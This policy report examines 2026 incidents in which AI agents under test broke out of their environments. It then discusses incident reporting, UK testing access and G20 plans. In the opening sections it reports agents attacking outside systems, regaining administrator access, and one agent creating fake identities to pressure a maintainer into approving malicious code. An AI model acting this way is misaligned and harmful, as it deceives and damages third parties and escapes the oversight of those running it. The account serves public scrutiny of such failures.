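In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

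Agents took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, AISI's instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means, though agents also took unsanctioned actions in some correctly configured runs.

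The tests did provide valuable evidence. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators had wondered whether the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were a stunt to show off their models. That is harder to believe now that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no model to sell, has seen similar behaviour in models from both companies. AISI had also never seen an agent try to deceive real people in this way. It has since found a safer way to study the problem, using tests run entirely in simulation. On 28 September it reported that, in such tests, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models.

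But AISI had also helped create the danger it was measuring. It had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and left the runs unmonitored while they were happening. It says these were common practices in the field, and that it did not reconsider them quickly enough as models improved. A general security alarm detected the problem on 28 July, up to three days after it began, and staff then shut down every run within an hour.

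AISI had some warning, because OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had escaped from a hacking test. Two days later Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests, and on 24 July it identified an intrusion by Mythos 5. The same model began misbehaving at AISI the next day. Anthropic's account lists the organisations it notified on 27 July, and AISI is not among them. If Anthropic warned AISI privately, the warning did not stop AISI's test runs. Government testing adds a second place where powerful models run without their usual safeguards, so government testers need to hear immediately about accidents elsewhere.

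AISI says it will require a specific justification for giving agents internet access, and is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test. AISI notified GitHub, the platform the agents had used, before publishing its report, and worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind.

### What the companies did without an order

There is a good case that voluntary oversight worked. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the link and told the public the day after. Anthropic searched for breaches that nobody had accused it of and published what it found within a week. Both companies gave far more technical detail than they needed just to limit the embarrassment.

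They also stopped some of their work. OpenAI ended the hacking test on 20 July, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. Anthropic suspended all its hacking tests, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training. The companies gave up research time, but the disruption was limited. OpenAI had never planned to release the research model, and said the incident had not affected the availability of its products.

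Both companies also brought in outside investigators. On 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page report, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

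Some of the decisions that most deserved scrutiny fell outside that period. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June a security alarm went off, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. It took the system offline, fixed some of the flaws and resumed hacking tests two days later. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed all of this itself, but the public has only OpenAI's analysis of why its staff did not act sooner.

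OpenAI also controlled when each fact came out. On 28 July it said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. A month later it added that a different internal model, from the same family as its next release, Astra, had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The first statement was true, but it would have left readers in July too reassured.

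Anthropic was discussing a wider review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts. AISI also intended to have METR review its incident and was still working out the scope. METR cannot require any of them to hand over documents, so the thoroughness of a review depends on how much access the organisation under investigation allows.

Google's conduct is harder to defend. It told the three companies and the authorities about the breaches, but told the public nothing until The Wall Street Journal reported the story. By then Google had known for at least seven weeks, and Anthropic had long since published its account of breaches in the same firm's tests. Google said it had not needed to announce the breaches because its safety checks had worked as intended. But Gemini stopped only after it had entered the three companies' systems, so the checks that should have kept it out had failed.

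OpenAI's prompt disclosure over Hugging Face is limited evidence of goodwill, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had itself found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI probably could not have kept its role secret for long. In the Medicare case, where the victim had noticed nothing, OpenAI took more than four weeks to disclose the incident. Anthropic's first disclosure is the best evidence for voluntary reporting, because the victims had not noticed anything either. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, after one of its researchers had resigned over safety concerns.

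### Whether a reporting duty would have changed the outcome

A law requiring developers to tell the victim and a named government office within three days of discovering such a breach would have had very different effects from case to case.

It would have made the most difference in Australia. OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 15 August, almost four weeks before it did. The report would also have gone to a named office instead of a public inbox, which would have saved some of the nine days it took for the news to reach the prime minister's office. The agent did little damage, so the main benefit would have been fixing the security hole before someone malicious found it.

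A duty to tell the government would not have helped the victims of Anthropic's models, because the company notified them on the third day. It would have informed a government, though, and a report shared quickly with AISI might have cut short its tests of Mythos 5. For Google and Meta, such a duty might have changed very little. Google says it notified the authorities anyway, and only a duty to publish would have informed everyone else.

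The Hugging Face attack is the only case in which a report might have prevented the breach, and only if the reporting duty had covered serious incidents inside the company. A report on what OpenAI found on 5 July would have been due by 8 July, leaving officials three days to grasp its importance and intervene before the attack began. It is optimistic to expect that they would have, since the leaders of OpenAI's own response team had not understood the significance of the agents' communication with one another.

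No reporting deadline would have helped in the months before the developers knew about the incidents. A deadline that starts at discovery can even give a company a reason to avoid looking closely. The law would therefore also need to require monitoring or make it safer for companies to report what they find.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare breach, including compulsory reporting within a fixed time, though it had not yet said how long companies would have. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that companies which report on time should get some protection from penalties. A new regulator would be able to test models and impose penalties. OpenAI had told the parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome compulsory reporting. The American task force, by contrast, demanded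 incident reports in October without waiting for a law.

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks politicians should apply existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones, according to Realtid's *AI tog hackade myndighet*. In Australia, however, HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

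## The US request to withhold models from British testers, September to October 2026

AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, and in September 2026 it became doubtful whether developers made that decision alone. Anthropic released a powerful new model without letting AISI test it first. The press then reported that the Trump administration had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. In October the British government said it had secured access. Much of this account comes from unnamed officials, and neither Anthropic nor the White House has publicly explained its part.

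### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the model has relaxed safeguards and was available only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group that Anthropic had formed around the first Mythos model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The company added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

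About a week later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model before its release, although comparable American organisations had. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the newspaper called this the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch. That can be true only since AISI's testing became routine, because Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024 without giving AISI time to test it. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. Publicly, the Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

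Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, officially confirmed this in mid-September in a letter to the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of release that no organisation outside the United States had the model. But he added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and could test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

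De Zoete had a point, since testing Astra gives AISI a fair idea of what the most advanced models can do. But it reveals little about the safeguards on Mythos 5.1, and AISI's own work has shown that the quality of safeguards varies between companies. The American institute's test results might have partly made up for this, but the Greek news site Reporter.gr notes that AISI did not say whether it had received any.

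### The request from Washington

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, now helps run the task force's working group on the White House Accord. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Politico relied on two anonymous sources, a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. The next day an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried.

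The senior official said the government wanted to review the models and make sure that American systems were secure before partners received them. This is reasonable up to a point, because attackers can use a model that is good at finding software flaws, and a government would want to fix its own systems before many people have access to the model. But letting AISI test Mythos 5.1 would probably have added little to the risk, since AISI is a small team in an allied government and Anthropic had already given the model to a group of American organisations.

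The official gave Politico another reason: "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Bloomberg, however, described the request as a change of policy, and the official's claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier access to Mythos, Fable and Astra, unless American officials had reviewed those models first. If they had, the policy might not have been new, because Britain can test a model after the Americans and still do so before its release. In practice, that depends on how long the American review takes and whether the developer waits for Britain before launching.

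Nobody has said publicly when the White House made the request, so it is unclear whether the request explains Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that it does. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, and Anthropic declined to comment. The company's remark about working with the US government is consistent with this explanation, but also with Anthropic making the decision on its own to avoid another export order like the one in June.

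It is also unclear whether the request covered the models that the two companies launched on 22 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* treated the request as covering them and called it a second blow to AISI, but neither company had confirmed this to the magazine.

Politico and Bloomberg both described a request, and neither mentioned a legal order, though some later reports called it a ban. Britain and the United States were therefore both asking for something the companies could lawfully refuse. But the companies had far more to lose by refusing Washington, which had forced Anthropic to switch off two models three months earlier.

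### How Britain regained access

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* carried a summary by Reuters, which said spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

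Argon is an odd example because the reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. Google's cooperation is weak evidence that the other two had resumed theirs. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that Narayan did not name every model AISI was testing.

In his speech, Narayan said the government had worked with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He mentioned the King's recent meeting with AI executives and discussions at the UN General Assembly. The Telegraph credited Narayan's own lobbying. He chose the word "retain" carefully, since ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1.

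The British account doesn't explain why American officials changed their minds. The King's meeting had taken place by 17 September, and Andy Burnham, the prime minister, met Trump on 22 September. Two days later Politico was still quoting a US official defending the policy. The meetings may have started discussions that later succeeded. Or American officials may simply have finished their review and no longer minded if Britain saw the models.

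| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release | Official: the AISI director's letter to MPs |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models | Two unnamed sources, then an unnamed British official |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Press reports; Anthropic declined to comment |
| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph's report, which fits the minister's statement about access |
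| AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October | Official: the minister's speech |
| AISI could again test new OpenAI and Anthropic models | Implied by the minister, but press reports of his speech name only Google's model |

Reports of the announcement also leave open whether American officials will still review each model first, and whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. According to NDTV Profit, when Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was, Narayan said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

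In September, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start" and said that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". The October reversal counts against the strongest version of his prediction, but AISI's access still depends on American goodwill.

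Narayan argued in a written statement to Parliament on the day of the speech that the government must be able to understand the risks for itself, "rather than relying solely on the companies" (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). AISI has the experts to do that, but it cannot examine a closed model without being given access.

### Would a statutory right of access have helped?

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said he was confident that President Trump would not oppose a British law requiring the leading developers to submit their models for testing before release, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. Britain had not passed such a law by September 2026, when the Trump administration was reportedly objecting even to voluntary British testing, at least until it had tested the models itself.

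Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had recently proposed a law on monitoring AI models, told reporters that anyone who wants to deploy a model in Britain should have to submit it there for testing. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, made a similar point about Mythos 5.1, writing that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth".

A law of this kind would forbid a developer to offer a frontier model to British customers until AISI had tested it. A developer that obeyed a US request to withhold a model from AISI would then lose British sales, at least for a time, which would give it a reason to press the White House to relent. It could also tell American officials that it was meeting a legal condition and had not chosen to favour a foreign agency. The law would work only if the developer valued British sales more than good relations with the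 White House, and if British officials could stop sales of an untested model, including sales through other companies' products.

The law would not have met the first of these conditions in the case of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was not offering the model to anyone outside the United States, so a rule about British sales would not have applied. Parliament could write a broader law covering any frontier developer with staff or offices in Britain. That might include Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, and OpenAI, which has promised to invest in a research centre there. But it would give companies a reason to put their offices elsewhere.

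The main objection to either law is that a developer would obey its home government and delay or withdraw the product in Britain. The best evidence for this is the export order of June 2026. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026) reports that a peer told the House of Lords that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the company cut off even its American customers to avoid difficulties in complying. A company willing to do that would be very unlikely to defy a similar order for the sake of its British sales, and a British statute could not protect it from punishment in the United States.

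The objection holds only if Washington would turn a request into an order. The administration clearly could, but in June it was acting on what it saw as a security flaw, whereas the September request concerned an ally's testers. It also appears to have given way within three weeks of Politico's report, which suggests that it did not care enough to use export controls. It might have cared more if Britain had demanded access by law. Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", and he could easily say the same of a right for foreign officials to inspect every new American model.

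The argument also depends on how much a delay would hurt each side. If an American review takes three weeks, a British law might only make customers wait a little longer for a model that AISI has tested. If it takes six months, British companies would fall behind foreign competitors, and ministers would come under pressure to waive the rule. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, warned in September that a country cut off from the most advanced AI could immediately become uncompetitive. The developers would also lose revenue, but probably only a small share of it, since Britain is a much smaller market than the United States. Anyone arguing for or against a law would need figures for the length of the reviews and the value of British sales.

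The European Union has binding rules on frontier models, but its cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 only on 10 September, after months of talks, and did not have Mythos 5.1 either. That agency does not enforce the AI Act, however, so its difficulties are weak evidence of what the Act can compel.

A British law would be most useful when the developer is reluctant and its home government does not object to testing. Meta's refusal to submit to testing in every jurisdiction, which Nick Clegg defended in 2024, may have been such a case. If the home government does object, the law could still keep an untested model off the British market, but it could not give AISI access to the model. The law could also require a developer to tell AISI in confidence why it was withholding a model, unless American law forbade that too. British officials would then know whether they needed to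 persuade the company or the White House.

Narayan did not announce a right of access in October. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that when a journalist asked whether domestic safeguards were futile unless Britain and the United States were more closely aligned, Narayan replied that Britain would go further than its allies where public safety required it.

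## Britain's plan for a G20 agreement on AI safety

Britain regained access to American models in October 2026 through private diplomacy, but its AI minister could not promise that the access would last. The government had already begun work on a more durable arrangement. It wants the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when its leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. It is relying on its convening power, with some help from the King, and on AISI's knowledge of frontier models.

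### The King's ten principles

On 17 September 2026, King Charles III hosted AI executives at Dumfries House, a country house outside Glasgow, to consider whether the industry could support a common set of principles. Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended, and Anthropic sent its head of global affairs. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that brings together American and European leaders, then ran confidential talks on the principles' wording. The King presented the result at Buckingham Palace on 4 December.

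The text is voluntary. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) summarises its ten principles:

1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense.
3. AI should serve people and the environment.
4. Power brings responsibility and must not go unchecked.
5. Humans must remain responsible when the stakes are highest.
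6. The principles apply in the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. People should share its benefits and burdens fairly.
9. AI can and should create more opportunities for decent work.
10. AI can and should extend the benefits of education to young and disadvantaged people.

These principles are even vaguer than the White House Accord, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken any of them. The launch statement, published in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), says the aim is to set out values and limits for judging later choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system.

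Two passages in the fuller text are more useful. The National quotes one, which says that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". That would put more responsibility on model developers than most existing law does. The other says that absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication (AI systems copying themselves without human help) and attacks on critical systems will require an international agreement. This second passage helps the British government, because companies that worked on the text can't easily argue later that no agreement is needed. But Infobae describes the text as the work of participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and their participation commits those companies less than their chief executives' signatures would.

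Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that the King can attract such guests partly because a palace has cachet and partly because Britain has an independent voice without leading the world in AI. The King also has no power to regulate his guests, so they risk little by attending. In December Anthropic sent its regional policy leader, who was less senior than its representative in September. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who leads an international association for safe and ethical AI, welcomed the principles but said that companies could not keep deciding alone what happens.

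### An "honest broker" at the United Nations

Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, announced the plan at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" that would use its year as G20 president to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). He argued that Britain was well placed to do this because it was America's closest ally and had deep ties to the EU and working relations with China, India and Brazil.

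Burnham's best credential as a broker was his closeness to the United States, but countries usually want a broker to be neutral. On the day of the speech, Britain and the United States announced a defence partnership on AI, intended partly to deter "those who threaten our security", as Burnham put it in The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. Chinese officials might reasonably doubt that Britain would be even-handed.

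The terms could also give Britain access to new frontier models. Burnham told the UN that the standards should ensure "the transparency and access we need". His office said officials had told AI leaders that Britain expected full visibility of new frontier models, according to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. Two days later Politico reported the American request to withhold such models from AISI. Because of that request, an international rule on access would be very valuable to Britain but difficult to get Washington to accept.

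### AISI's letter and the prime minister's evidence

Burnham named the plan and set out its contents on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He based much of his case on a letter AISI had written to him the day before, which he had asked the institute to publish.

AISI wrote that companies are increasingly using AI to build their next models and that, as a result, "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better ones without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". It was "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes AISI's view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations"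 and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

The point about safety techniques has the best support. AISI's testers had got past the safeguards of every system covered in its 2025 trends report, and AI agents in its own tests had taken unsanctioned actions on the internet in July. The claim is also modest, since a lack of evidence that the techniques will work does not mean they will fail.

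The claim about self-improvement is harder for outsiders to check. Only the developers know in detail how much of their research AI does, and AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train the leading models, so AISI probably has to rely partly on what the companies tell it. The companies have a commercial interest in making their models sound powerful, although warning about loss of control would be an unusual way to advertise them. The forecast that follows from this claim is worded with "could" and "highly uncertain", which are compatible with almost any probability.

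Burnham was less cautious. He told MPs that "we're at the tipping point" where AI could become a technology that does significant harm (Associated Press, 2026). He also said that AI tools had enabled a recent cyberattack that forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, and that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These attacks are good reasons to worry about misuse, but they provide very little evidence about whether AI will soon improve itself without human direction, because a criminal can use AI as a tool while keeping full control of it.

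AISI's letter justifies preparing for the possibility of losing control of AI even if the chance is fairly small, because the harm could be severe and negotiations take a long time, but it does not show that the danger is close.

### Turning four guardrails into obligations

The government wants international agreement on four "guardrails", covering human control, openness about risks, independent checking and public benefit. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets them out in one sentence. For now they are aims, and governments could endorse all four without agreeing on what any developer must do.

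The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Nobody can fully verify that a model does what people want, but monitoring and intervention are much easier to check. An obligation would have to specify which models it covers, which kinds of work a company must monitor in real time, and the maximum time between an alarm and a shutdown. A company could then prove that it complies by running a drill in front of inspectors. The obligation would also have to specify who can order a shutdown, since OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the alarm in June.

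If the main worry is self-improvement, the text must also say which decisions in developing a new model need a person's approval. It would need to require some evidence of real review, such as records of what the employee examined and how often employees reject a change. Otherwise, an employee could comply by accepting hundreds of changes a day because an AI system recommends them.

Britain already has a model for openness in the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services, such as health, energy and water, to report serious attacks within 24 hours or risk fines. Under the guardrail, by contrast, developers should be open about what they know and "quick to report incidents". That wording is vague enough that OpenAI might have described its four-week delay in the Medicare case as quick.

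An incident-reporting rule for developers would have to define an incident, specify whether failures contained within the company count, and set a deadline in hours or days. It would also have to specify which government developers must notify first. When an American company's agent enters an Australian system, both governments have a claim to be notified, and a report to Washington alone would not help the people running that system. The broader duty to be open about risks needs its own list of documents, such as the results of tests for biological and hacking capabilities, with dates for giving them to governments and the public.

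Under the guardrail on checking, independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Britain has most at stake in this guardrail, but it omits the word "access", which Burnham had used at the UN ten weeks earlier. Both AISI and an auditor hired by the developer under the White House Accord might count as independent experts. A strong obligation would specify who chooses and pays the experts, which models, safeguards and internal records they may see, how long before release they receive them, and whether they may publish what they find. It would also have to specify what happens when the developer's home government objects, since otherwise the events of September could happen again without anyone breaking the agreement.

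The final guardrail combines two very different aims, making AI serve science and medicine and keeping it away from bad actors. A developer could meet a precise rule on misuse, for example by verifying the identity of customers who want advanced hacking or biological capabilities and letting outsiders test its safeguards. The aim of serving science and medicine is closer to industrial policy. Governments could promise computing power or money for medical research, and anyone could check whether they had provided it. But the guardrail is worded as a statement that the public can be confident AI is a force for good, which gives developers and governments no obligation that they could breach.

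### How the G20 reaches an agreement

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, as B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) notes. One member holds the presidency each year. The United States has it in 2026, and Britain takes over in January 2027. The president chairs the meetings, sets the agenda and oversees the drafting. Britain will have a year of preparatory talks, compared with the two days it had at Bletchley.

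The G20 works by consensus, so the country holding the presidency cannot impose an agreement on the others. The group has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or court, and a government that ignores a G20 declaration faces no penalty. Consensus is only a custom, however. When the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, the other leaders issued a declaration without it. They could do the same in Manchester, but an agreement on frontier AI would lose most of its value without the United States, the government with the most influence over the developers.

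### The comparison with 2008

Burnham answers doubts about the forum by citing its response to the 2008 financial crisis. He told the UN that the G20 had formed small working groups then, and that this method "worked" to establish principles for each country to implement, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026).

He is broadly right about the history. The G20's leaders met in Washington in November 2008 and set up four working groups, each led by officials from two countries. The groups reported in time for the London summit the following April, which Gordon Brown hosted. The leaders in London agreed to create the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial reforms. In 2010 the Basel Committee, where banking regulators write common standards, agreed the rules known as Basel III. Among other things, these required a bank's common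 equity, its most reliable protection against losses, to equal at least 4.5% of its assets, weighted by risk.

Governments probably put the principles into practice for reasons other than the working groups. National regulators already had legal powers over banks, so they could turn an international standard into a domestic rule. The standard included numbers, and the Basel Committee published reviews of how faithfully its members had adopted the rules. Banks that wanted to work abroad had to satisfy foreign regulators. Governments had also just spent vast sums rescuing banks, so few needed persuading that the risk was real. Even so, the United States and the EU delayed parts of the later Basel rules.

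The Manchester Compact has few of these advantages. AISI can help write technical standards, much as the Basel Committee did, but many G20 members have no regulator with clear powers over frontier developers. Britain doesn't have one either, because ministers have put international principles ahead of a national law. The Compact also lacks an advantage the G20 had in 2009, when the country where the crisis began wanted an agreement.

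The comparison suggests that the British presidency should try to create a permanent body that turns principles into standards and publicly names countries that have not adopted them. Such a body, which the Seoul commitments lacked, would matter much more than a set of principles.

### AISI's standards and the Miami summit

The plan's first test was due before Britain took over the presidency. AISI was to publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders met in Miami in December 2026, so that governments could discuss them there. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes the standards as proposed technical standards. Neither the publication nor the meeting had taken place when Burnham gave his evidence on 30 November. The four guardrails would benefit most from common definitions of an incident and of adequate access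 for testers, because every other term depends on them.

AISI is a credible author. Since December 2025 Britain has coordinated the international network of institutes that test AI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI can therefore draw on what the members learned from the joint tests about differences in method. It also has far more money than its American counterpart, which the Trump administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The British budget in November added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, though the government did not say how much of it AISI would get.

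The network is less useful for persuading the rest of the G20. Eight of its ten founding members belong to the G20 in their own right, but China, India, Brazil and Russia are not in the network. They may see its standards as already settled by America's friends. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could help. A government without its own testers would gain from joining, and it might trust a test more if its officials had taken part.

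### The American and Chinese positions

Donald Trump is the main obstacle. Hours before Burnham spoke at the UN, Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in AI and again called concerns about it a "hoax". He had already written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that the White House is wary of anything that could make American companies lose ground to their Chinese rivals.

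Trump's speeches leave less room for an agreement than his administration's actions do. The White House Accord and his task force's demand for incident reports overlap with three of Burnham's four guardrails. Trump has rejected foreign or global control over American companies, but he might accept a text that leaves each government to apply the guardrails to its own developers, especially if he could present it as other countries following America's example.

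That kind of agreement would bring in countries that have no such rules, but it would require little of OpenAI or Anthropic beyond what they have already promised, and it would not secure AISI's access to their models. Britain may therefore have to choose between getting the United States to sign and securing that access, which is the term it most needs.

China has shown more interest in international institutions. Its premier, Li Qiang, spoke at the UN in September 2025 and proposed new ones for AI (Edwards, 2025, *Li Qiang at the U.N*). But China did not join the Bletchley statement on testing, and it still has reason to refuse inspections of its models. It will probably find the guardrail on public benefit easiest to accept and independent checking hardest.

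The United States and China don't need Britain to bring them together, since they agreed in September to hold their own dialogue on AI. The Compact could extend whatever they accept there to other countries, but a British chairman is unlikely to rescue the talks if they go badly. China can also turn to the UN, which launched a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*, UN Secretary-General Guterres said it would give every country a seat at the table. The G20 can't offer that, although a smaller group may find it easier to agree on specifics.

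### Countries and companies that want more

The day before Burnham's UN speech, Norway and Finland launched an appeal for binding safety measures for advanced AI. More than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. They warned that the technology could develop faster than people's ability to control it. AISI would write something similar in November. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the appeal.

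Among these countries, Germany and Canada are G20 members and could help Britain press for firm obligations, but each obligation would make a consensus with Trump less likely. The National reports that the British government has talked of a regulatory "coalition of the willing", which suggests a way round this. All G20 members could sign a general text while a smaller group accepted deadlines, access rules and reviews, much as happened with the testing statement at Bletchley. The smaller group could not compel American developers through the US government, but it could set common conditions for selling frontier models in its members' markets, which together are much larger than Britain's.

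Some people in Britain want more than a G20 agreement. In September Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, asked Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD for a treaty on superintelligence. In its reply, quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Cabinet Office agreed that no country could tackle the risks alone but promised only more testing and research. Unlike a G20 declaration, a treaty would bind the governments that ratified it. But it would take longer, and the American Senate would probably have to approve it.

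Several company leaders have asked for more coordination. Sam Altman of OpenAI raised the subject at the UN Security Council the day after Burnham's speech, and Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, has called for international standards. In November Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a second essay on pacing the frontier, which proposed laws on risk assessment, testing, audits and independent evaluators, as well as ways to manage the speed of development. These leaders have reason to want a common rule, because it would also slow their rivals, which Anthropic's own pledge to pause could not do.

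Their support makes it harder for Trump to claim that an agreement would be an attack on American industry, but they may not accept Britain's terms. The Associated Press' *British PM says warnings about AI must be heeded* suggests that getting companies to agree to rules on transparency and access will be even harder than persuading governments. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI only three weeks before the speech. Amodei also supports tighter controls on China's access to advanced chips, which are unlikely to make Beijing more cooperative.

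Timing is another problem. Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, and he wants work on the guardrails to begin at once. At the pace of progress AISI has measured, standards written for late-2026 models could be out of date before anyone signs them. The Compact will therefore need a way to revise its technical terms without another meeting of 21 leaders.

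## Binding rules in the European Union and US states

The European Union and three American states have already put into law some of what Britain wants the G20 to accept. Their officials have, or will soon have, powers over developers that AISI lacks. Most of these powers are so new that they have produced few results.

### Duties on the most capable models

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). These companies must keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

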